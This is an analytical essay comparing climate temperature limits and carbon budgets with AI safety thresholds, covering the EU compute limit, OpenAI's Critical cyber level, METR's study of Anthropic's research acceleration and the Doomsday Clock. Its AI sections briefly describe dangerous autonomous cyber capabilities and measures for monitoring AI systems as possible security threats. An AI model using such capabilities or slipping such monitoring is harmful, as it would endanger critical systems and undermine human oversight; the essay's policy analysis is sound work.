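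The EU's own figures fail this test. In 2005 it cited estimates that 2.5 °C of warming could cost up to 2% of the world's annual output, and that climate policy would slow economic growth by 0.003% a year. Jaeger and Jaeger used these figures to compare limits of 2.5 °C and 2 °C. The stricter limit would prevent damage worth about 0.5% of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%. Because the benefits are so much larger than the costs, these figures imply that the EU should have chosen an even lower limit, such as 1 °C or even 0.5 °C.

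Nordhaus, the economist who had first suggested two degrees, reached the opposite result. By 2008 he calculated that the best course would let warming reach about 3.5 °C around 2200. Jaeger and Jaeger could also draw cost and benefit curves that made two degrees look about right, using numbers from the Stern Review, an influential report on the economics of climate change. Because cost-benefit analysis can support anything from 0.5 to 3.5 °C, it does not explain why governments chose two. The timing doesn't fit that explanation either, since the EU adopted the limit nine years before it made the economic case.

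Jaeger and Jaeger prefer to see two degrees as a focal point, an option that parties converge on because each expects the others to choose it. They imagine a dozen strangers flown to Paris who will each win a million dollars if they all meet on Sunday at noon. With no agreed meeting place, many would go to the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, many European cities have a speed limit of 50 km/h, although 47 or 53 would work about as well.

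This explanation fits the history best. Scientists, ministers and campaigners supported two degrees for different reasons, and the target survived both the change from 550 to 450 ppm and new evidence of harm at lower temperatures. But the game in Paris leaves out a central difficulty of climate policy. Every player in the game gains by turning up, whereas a country that leaves the emission cuts to others saves money and still enjoys most of the benefit. Governments could therefore settle on two degrees without agreeing to take the action it required.

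Jaeger and Jaeger reply that some countries can cut emissions and strengthen their economies even if their competitors do nothing. Solar and wind power later grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, which gives this some support. But cheap electricity would have attracted buyers even without a temperature limit.

They also considered 2 a much better focal point than 1.5, but acknowledged that another number might replace it. Five years later governments added 1.5 °C, and in 2026 the main annual reports on emissions measured progress mostly against that figure.

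### From a limit to a carbon budget

A thermostat setting would be useless to someone who did not know which switch to turn. The temperature limit became more practical once researchers found that warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted:

W = kE

Here W is the warming, E is total emissions to date and k is the warming per tonne. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimate that five more years of emissions at the current level would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C. This makes k about 0.0005 °C per billion tonnes.

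Because of this relationship, any limit implies a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before reaching it:

B = (L − T − N) / k

L is the limit, T is the warming people have caused so far, and N is the further warming expected from other causes, such as methane. According to *全球增溫控在1.5度內 碳預算估不到4年耗盡* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, human activity had caused 1.37 °C of warming by 2025. If N were zero, the budget for 1.5 °C would have been 0.13 / 0.0005 = 260 billion tonnes at that point, and emissions in 2026 would have reduced it to about 217 billion.

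The published figure is lower. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes. Published budgets leave room for other greenhouse gases, and the value of k used here is rounded, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The project, an international group of researchers, expects people to emit 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, a record. At that rate the budget would last

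150 / 43.3 = 3.5 years

and would run out in 2030. If emissions instead fell by the same amount each year until they reached zero, the total would be half of today's annual emissions multiplied by the number of years. To stay within 150 billion tonnes, the world would have to reach zero in 150 / (43.3 / 2) = 6.9 years.

Another half a degree makes a great difference. At 0.0005 °C per billion tonnes, it adds 1,000 billion tonnes to the budget.

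| Limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years at 2026 emissions | Years to reach zero in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 150 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 °C | About 1,150 | 27 | 53 |

The value for 2 °C is a rough extension of the published budget and is probably too high, because other gases would cause some of the extra warming. Still, it shows how much the choice of limit matters. The lower limit would require the world to stop emitting carbon dioxide within a few years, while the higher one would allow roughly a working lifetime.

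So little of the budget for 1.5 °C is left that small errors also make a large difference to it. If the estimate of past warming is wrong by 0.05 °C, the budget changes by 100 billion tonnes, two-thirds of what is left. Uncertainty about current emissions matters far less. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) estimates that the year's change in fossil emissions will be between a fall of 1.5% and a rise of 0.6%, a spread of less than one billion tonnes.

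### Too strict, too loose or the wrong quantity

Economists have mostly criticised the limit as too strict. Richard Tol, in *Europe's long-term climate target* (2007), argued that the EU had relied on thin arguments and a narrow choice of studies, and that cost-benefit analyses favoured weaker targets. He also noted that an influential estimate of how many people would face water shortages did not account for their ability to adapt. The main reply is that cost-benefit analyses depend heavily on contested assumptions, including how much weight to give losses a century from now. Jaeger and Jaeger add that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, in many cases, different people's preferences cannot be consistently combined into one ranking. Choosing a single "optimal" temperature for the world therefore involves an unstated decision about whose losses count.

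The small island states objected to that decision. Petra Tschakert, a geographer who took part in expert discussions with governments as an IPCC author, supported them in *1.5°C or 2°C* (2015). She considered two degrees inadequate because warming was already harming ecosystems and livelihoods, and pointed out that most members of the climate convention preferred 1.5 °C. Opponents of the lower limit could argue that even two degrees was barely achievable, without having to show that it was harmless. In 2007 the IPCC had found that two degrees might already be out of reach if the climate proved very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Both sides could be right, because how much warming people can tolerate and how much they can still prevent are separate questions.

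Reto Knutti and colleagues wrote in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016) that no scientific assessment had clearly justified two degrees as a safe level, and that science alone could not determine a safe level because people must decide which risks to accept. Defenders of the limit can accept both points. Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, has compared it to a speed limit, which officials set by experience and judgment, although the danger at any speed depends on the road and the driver. A simple limit is easier to follow than one that varies with every circumstance. But Betts's defence only works if people know that the limit involves a judgment, and the Copenhagen Accord had presented it as the scientific view.

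In *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal* (2014), David Victor and Charles Kennel objected to using temperature for the goal. Surface temperature had risen little for more than a decade, although carbon dioxide was still accumulating and the oceans were still taking up heat. They proposed that governments instead follow several "vital signs", including ocean heat and the concentration of carbon dioxide, which the Keeling curve already records. Knutti and colleagues disagreed, considering temperature the best quantity for a climate target. Short pauses are a good reason not to judge policy by a few years of temperature, but they matter much less for a limit on the long-term average. The carbon budget connects that limit to emissions.

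The budget, however, covers the whole world's emissions, for which no single government is responsible. The political scientist Oliver Geden argued in *An actionable climate target* (2016) that net zero emissions would guide policy better than a temperature target. Voters can ask a government when it will stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, but if the world warms by two degrees, every government can blame the others. But two countries that both reach net zero in 2050 may emit very different amounts before then, so a net-zero date still needs a budget alongside it.

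Governments can also announce net-zero targets without meeting them. UNEP estimates that warming would reach about 2.1 °C if countries kept all their climate pledges and net-zero promises, but 2.8 °C by 2100 under their current policies.

It is hard to establish whether the limit has reduced emissions. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the decade to 2025, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies contributed to the slowdown, but governments also had other reasons for those policies, such as cleaner air and less dependence on imported fuel.

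### When does warming pass 1.5 °C?

Human-caused warming in 2025 was estimated at 1.37 °C, which is below the 1.5 °C line, although temperatures over a single year and a single month have exceeded it. Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) notes that 2024 was the first calendar year with an average temperature more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. September 2026 was 1.63 °C above that level.

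The temperature for a single month or year includes natural variation, especially from El Niño, which temporarily warms the surface and was strong in 2026. The Paris Agreement doesn't specify how many years to average, but UNEP and most climate scientists apply its limits to averages over decades. One year's temperature therefore can't show that a limit has been breached or that a breach has ended.

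Averaging over 20 years also delays detection of a crossing by about a decade. If the underlying temperature rises by a steady 0.25 °C a decade, the average of the latest 20 years describes conditions about ten years ago and is roughly 0.24 °C below the current level. When that average reaches 1.5 °C, the underlying temperature is already about 1.74 °C. Estimates of human-caused warming avoid most of this delay, but they are less direct than a thermometer reading because researchers have to separate human influence from natural variation statistically.

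Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues (2025) found that, for lower levels of warming that the world had already passed, the first single year above each level fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. If the same pattern holds for 1.5 °C, then 2024, the first year above that level, probably falls within the first 20-year period that will average 1.5 °C.

### Overshoot

By October 2026 the dispute over single years mattered less, because UNEP no longer expected the world to stay below the limit on any definition. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports UNEP's conclusion that exceeding 1.5 °C is "imminent and unavoidable". Even in the most favourable scenario UNEP assessed, warming reaches 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. Countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to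 follow that path, but their current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

UNEP described this scenario as "still aligned" with the Paris Agreement. On the same day, the UN's information office for Western Europe announced that the 1.5 °C goal was "no longer viable" (UNRIC, *Climate*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "Overshoot is not surrender" (The Brussels Times, *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*, 2026). Someone who read only the information office's headline would have concluded that the goal could no longer be met, whereas UNEP and Guterres now treated 1.5 °C as a level to return to after exceeding it.

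UNEP also had to change how its annual report calculates the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what the limit requires. The old scenario for 1.5 °C assumed that deep cuts would begin in 2020, but they did not. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, puts the 2035 gap at 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the old scenario and 16 billion under the new overshoot scenario. Changing the scenario alone reduced the gap by more than a third.

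UNEP published both numbers and explained the change, but a reader who compares only each year's headline figure could mistake the revision for progress. This is a version of the shifting baseline, in a figure that was meant to prevent it. Once a limit is out of reach, the organisation that tracks it has to choose between reporting an impossible requirement every year and adopting an easier one.

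Returning to 1.5 °C would be far harder than staying below it would have been. UNEP estimates that returning would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently. Newer removal methods, which exclude tree planting, currently remove about two million tonnes a year, less than the world emits from fossil fuels in 30 minutes. New forests remove much more, but deforestation still releases more than they take up.

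In 2010, Jaeger and Jaeger already expected warming to overshoot two degrees. They did not think this would discredit the limit, just as drivers who speed do not show that a speed limit is wrong. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a speeding driver can slow down within seconds, whereas the warming would last for decades and some of the damage to ice sheets and coral reefs could be permanent. A driver can also expect a fine, but the Paris Agreement sets no penalty for reaching 1.5 °C.

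The 1.5 °C limit still has some use after the world passes it, because people can use it to measure how far and for how long temperatures overshoot. The two-degree limit also remains, and current pledges would leave emissions in 2035 6 billion tonnes above a path that stays below it, a smaller gap than for 1.5 °C. But people who thought of 1.5 °C as the point where catastrophe suddenly begins might now decide that it is too late to act, or that the warnings were exaggerated. UNEP tries to prevent both reactions by stressing in its report that the risks increase with every fraction of a degree and every year above the limit.

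## What makes a threshold work, and the thresholds proposed for AI

A temperature limit turns gradual warming into a yes-or-no question, such as whether it has passed 1.5 °C. Experiments suggest that people take a change more seriously when they see it in this form, and that groups cooperate better when they know exactly where a limit lies. The thresholds proposed for AI have only some of the features that produce these effects.

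### Why a lake that stops freezing is so striking

Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 Americans about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. They randomly assigned each person to see either a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019 or a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter.

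The researchers generated the graphs in 18 pairs. Both graphs in a pair had the same correlation between the year and the outcome, so neither showed a stronger trend. The correlation ranged from 0.1, which is barely visible, to 0.7, which is obvious.

Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10. After the researchers excluded 33 people who failed an attention check or barely looked at the graph, the average was 7.5 in the lake group and 6.6 in the temperature group. Ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 2.25, so the standardised difference is

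d = (7.5 − 6.6) / 2.25 = 0.40

with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.54. This is a moderate effect. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the temperature group about 61% of the time.

The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the temperature group had seen temperature data. The difference in perceived impact appeared again in a replication with 440 people. It also appeared when a test with 301 people added a trend line to the temperature graph, so the temperature group had not simply overlooked the warming.

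Liu and colleagues suspected that people saw a sudden break in the lake data. They asked 398 new participants whether the graph contained a point where the pattern clearly changed. In the lake group, 73% said yes, compared with 56% in the temperature group, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. The data contained no such point, because the researchers had generated all of it with a constant rate of change.

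People who saw a break rated the impact of climate change at 7.65 on average, compared with 6.7 for everyone else. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because some graphs had stronger trends than others, and a strong trend could make people both see a break and give a high rating.

To find out where the illusion comes from, the researchers built a statistical model that searches a series for the most likely position of one break:

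P(i | X) ∝ P(i) × P(x₁, …, xᵢ | θ₁) × P(xᵢ₊₁, …, x_N | θ₂)

X is the series of N years, i is the last year before the break, and θ₁ and θ₂ describe the data before and after the break. They are the chances of freezing in any one winter for the lake, and averages for temperature. The model starts by giving every year the same probability, P(i), of being the last before the break, then gives more weight to the years that make the observed data most probable.

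The temperature version also includes a variance, which measures how widely individual winters scatter around the average. A slow rise can look like ordinary scatter, so the model spreads the probability of a change over many years. A record of frozen and unfrozen winters has no separate variance, so the model can account for fewer frozen winters only by a change in the chance of freezing, and it identifies a few likely years. When the researchers gave the temperature version an artificially small variance, it also began to identify particular years.

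The model assumes exactly one break and estimates only its location. It therefore explains why a break seems easier to locate in the lake data, but not why people believe in a break rather than a gradual decline.

In a final experiment, 247 people saw real records from one of five lakes, and the lake graphs again produced higher ratings of impact than the temperature graphs (7.76 against 6.71). The researchers had picked the five lakes with the strongest freezing trends but used the local temperatures as they were, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a real difference between the trends.

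Giving a rating on a screen is also very different from voting or changing policy. Participants took about two minutes, saw 80 years of data at once and did not have to give anything up. Liu and colleagues leave to later research whether yes-or-no data leads to action, and whether people would get used to an unfrozen lake as they do to warm weather.

People who mistake a gradual change for a sudden break may also conclude that nothing was wrong before the break and that nothing can be done after it. The experiments used a yes-or-no result for every winter, whereas a threshold for AI is usually crossed only once. The closest AI equivalent to the winter results would be a record of whether each new system could do one particular dangerous thing.

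### Known and uncertain limits

Groups also behave differently when they know where a limit lies. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They gave players in groups of ten money to keep or contribute to a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player suffered a large loss. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and make a non-binding pledge.

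Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 units. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough to reach it, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, even though the players could still agree on targets.

An example with invented amounts shows why. Ten players must together pay €100, or each loses €30. If nine have paid €10 each, the tenth saves €10 by refusing but loses €30, so paying is also in that player's own interest.

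Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between €50 and €150. Within that range, each extra euro lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.30 to the player who pays it. Since the euro costs that player €1, a selfish player keeps it. For the ten players together, the same euro is worth €3, so the group would do best to pay the full €150. In general, a player gains

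L / R

from each euro paid, where L is the player's loss and R is the width of the range. Paying is worthwhile for a selfish player only if this is more than 1. In the example, cooperation can last only while the range is narrower than €30.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in which the tipping point could lie. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost always failed once it passed a certain width.

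AI developers are in a situation more like the uncertain game, since nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before a catastrophe becomes likely. A government can set an exact limit, but the level at which the danger begins would still be unknown. The players in the uncertain game could also choose an exact target, and they missed it because nothing happened at the target. But if each player in the example had to pay a €30 fine whenever the group collected less than €100, the incentives would be the same as with a known threshold.

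The games are simpler than an AI race, which probably makes cooperation easier in them. Every player stood to lose the same amount, and nobody gained an advantage over the others by refusing to cooperate. In an AI race, a company that keeps developing while its rivals stop could win most of the market.

### Four conditions

The experiments suggest four conditions for a working threshold:

1. An agreed instrument. People who dislike the result should still accept the measurement.
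2. A known location. Everyone should be able to say beforehand which readings would count as a crossing.
3. A visible crossing. People outside the organisation that takes the measurement should be able to tell that it has happened.
4. An agreed response. Something specific should follow, and the people who have to act should know what it is.

A frozen lake meets all four conditions without negotiation, because anyone can see the ice and skaters stay off it when it gets too thin. The 1.5 °C warming limit is exact, and good instruments track the temperature, but scientists must average over many years to establish that the limit has been crossed, and countries never agreed on a penalty.

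### The EU's limit on training compute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known numerical threshold for AI. It applies to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, the law presumes that the model's capabilities pose a risk to society as a whole.

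A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the limit.

The developer can do this calculation before training begins, which is a considerable advantage over testing the finished model. The threshold is exact, and the law requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

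Compute has weaker construct validity as a measure of danger. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute. If they halved the compute required every year, after three years a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the limit. Developers can also improve a model's answers without adding training compute, by letting it run longer each time someone uses it. And a large model trained for a harmless purpose may cross the limit without being dangerous.

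The law allows for these errors. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the limit, the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can change the number. Crossing the limit therefore starts an official examination but does not prove that a model is dangerous. Outsiders also can't easily tell when a model has crossed it, because they can usually only estimate how much compute a company used.

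### OpenAI's Critical level

AI developers' safety policies mostly define thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for several kinds of risk. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

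This threshold describes danger much more directly than a FLOP count, but it is harder to measure. People can disagree over how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. OpenAI also runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. On 1 September *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and OpenAI says the public version refuses requests for advanced cyber work.

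The level did make the crossing visible, because OpenAI announced it by name before the release and journalists could report it as an event. "Cannot rule out" was also a useful early warning, since a company that waits for proof may not get it until somebody uses the model in an attack.

The response was less clear. The April 2025 framework said that OpenAI would halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This doesn't forbid release, and it leaves OpenAI to decide which safeguards are adequate. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and in September it released the model with restrictions. The Critical level plausibly influenced both decisions, though a company might have restricted a model it knew could break into well-defended systems even without a framework.

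### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic has a threshold for the speed of AI progress as well as for what a single model can do. The concern is that AI could speed up its own development so much that dangerous abilities appear before anyone has prepared for them. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, Zinner (2026) explains how the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defines the threshold.

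One way to meet the threshold is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its models do not seem close to this. The other way is for AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier pace, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

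Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple model of the difference. Discoveries depend on researchers' labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, K, and both matter equally:

discoveries = L^½ × K^½

If computing power stays the same, researchers need four times as much labour to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times as much to make them three times as fast. Cotra thinks AI software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because capabilities also depend on the compute used for training, which AI does not speed up in the same way. That would take four to nine times as much labour, or perhaps ten times once researchers have made the easier discoveries.

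According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model reported a similar increase, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. This is weak support for Cotra's estimate, because the figure came partly from informal polls, and developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence, finding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's survey had a small sample and imprecise questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

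Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR also saw a private version and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

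METR then investigated the pace directly in a study that its staff worked on from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November. According to thezvi, a newsletter on AI that quotes the study at length, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews with key employees.

The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

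| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| The private version of that report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| METR's measurement from test scores, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment, November | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

These estimates all indicate that progress has become faster, but they differ on whether its speed has doubled. METR's interval includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2, so its measurement alone is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

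The choice of baseline makes this worse. METR compared the recent pace with earlier growth, but the policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic made without significant help from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If the fastest earlier stretch was 12 points a year, the factor is 19 / 12, or about 1.6. METR warned that it might have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, or because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently increased again.

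Experts therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that they had done so by 15 July, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

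Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

### A crossing by expectation

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner reports that in early November, the company wrote in its filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the version of 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published a report saying that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

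The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it has observed. There is a good reason for this. Suppose the pace suddenly doubles and the company measures progress over the previous 12 months. After m months, the measured acceleration is

1 + m / 12

so it reaches 1.5 after half a year and 2 only after a full year. By then the company has already made a year's worth of faster progress. The 20-year average for global temperature has the same weakness, though a delay of a year probably matters more in AI development.

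An expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name specific models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration. Anthropic also redacted material from METR's public study, including forecasts for future models. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk.

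The crossing was hard to see in other ways too. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, only the change in the filing. Part of the acceleration came from models the public could not use, so someone who followed only the released models would have seen a slower change. According to thezvi, a recent Anthropic report on one of its smaller models had put the factor at about 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9.

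### What happened after the crossing

Anthropic's policy does list steps to take at the threshold. Zinner describes plans to record all critical AI development activity, to use AI to watch for security threats from employees and AI systems, and to test more systematically whether models behave as their developers intend. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

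In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge, the policy's strongest response, in February 2026, before announcing that it had crossed the threshold. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

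On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and its alignment work. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough to begin training.

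Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. If this was the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before declaring the threshold met, so the declaration cannot have caused it. The company may still have been reacting to the same evidence of acceleration. The filing gives outsiders some reason to believe a delay took place, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences.

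### Should a threshold be movable?

The main argument for moving thresholds is that people set them with limited knowledge. If climate negotiators had kept treating 550 ppm of carbon dioxide as the level that corresponds to two degrees of warming, the limit would have been less safe. In AI, the knowledge behind a threshold becomes outdated much faster. If the same amount of training compute produces a far more capable model than it did three years ago, a fixed compute limit permits more dangerous models over time.

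A fixed threshold can be too strict as well. Safeguards may improve enough that developers can safely release a model with abilities that once seemed alarming. Companies that have to treat harmless models as dangerous will take the rules less seriously, and may put their effort into staying just below the threshold.

The argument against moving thresholds is strongest when a company can move its own. A company gains most from loosening a threshold when it is about to cross it, because that is when the precautions become expensive. It may sincerely believe that the old threshold was wrong, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or is making an excuse. Barrett and Dannenberg's results add a further objection. If companies expect one another to move their thresholds, they face the same incentive as players in the uncertain game, where each does better by contributing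 less.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. If only one developer pauses, less careful rivals may take the lead and the danger may not decrease. But if every company makes its restraint depend on its rivals, none has to go first. Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic promise to slow down only if all its competitors did as "a pledge that never has to be kept". A law could avoid this problem by requiring the same response from everyone, and on 30 November Amodei asked Congress for one. He wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

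Much of the disagreement is about who changes a threshold and how. The Commission can change the EU's compute limit, but the companies that must obey it cannot. A developer could at least publish its results under both the old and the new definition, as UNEP did when it changed its scenario for 1.5 °C, so that readers do not mistake a looser rule for lower risk. It could also adopt stricter thresholds immediately but wait several months before adopting looser ones. That would let it respond quickly to new dangers and prevent it from relaxing a threshold just before a model crosses it.

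## The Doomsday Clock and the AI clocks modelled on it

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock face on which midnight stands for a man-made global catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded in 1945, announces the setting each January. Its latest statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (27 January 2026), put the hands closer to midnight than ever before. A group of experts agrees on the setting without using a test, whereas a capability threshold needs at least a rough test to show when a model has crossed it.

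### From magazine cover to expert board

In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists changed from a newsletter to a magazine, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the first cover. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because the position "suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, turned the drawing into an indicator in 1949, when he told Langsdorf to move the hands to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. He took advice but decided the clock's setting himself until his death in 1973. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explains in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the job then passed to the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, whose members specialize in nuclear weapons, climate and technology. The board also consults a group of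 sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, who had attended the board's annual conference the year before, described the procedure on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy (2012). Experts spent a day giving talks on subjects such as nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and climate change, and the board then met in private to decide whether to move the hands. The board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in previous years. Bronson says no computer produces the number.

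| Year | Setting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Collapse of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
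| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change and new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate risks, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggression and rivalry among the major powers |

The Clock covered only nuclear war for most of its history. The Bulletin formally added climate change in 2007. AI came later, and *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?* (Kelvey, 2023) lists it among the risks the board had recently begun to consider.

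In the 2026 statement, AI appears mostly as something that worsens other dangers. The board warns that people could use it to design new pathogens and spread disinformation, and that the United States, Russia and China are building it into their armed forces. The longer *Disruptive technologies* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command has said a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could become part of the systems that inform that decision. The board thinks that relying heavily on systems nobody can inspect would be dangerous even with a human in charge. This resembles the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people keep their formal role but lose real influence. The board does not say how much AI contributed to the four-second move.

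### What is a second worth?

The Clock's hands moved 60 seconds closer to midnight in 1953 and four seconds closer in 2026. If every second represents the same amount of danger, the arrival of hydrogen bombs was 15 times as important as the events of 2025. If proportions matter instead, the 1953 move was about seven times as important, because it cut the remaining time by a third and the 2026 move cut it by 4.5%. The Clock has no unit that would settle which reading is right. When the board moved the hands by one second in 2025, it explained that the world was already so close to the edge that even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. A second therefore represented more danger in 2025 than in 1953, but nobody has said how much more.

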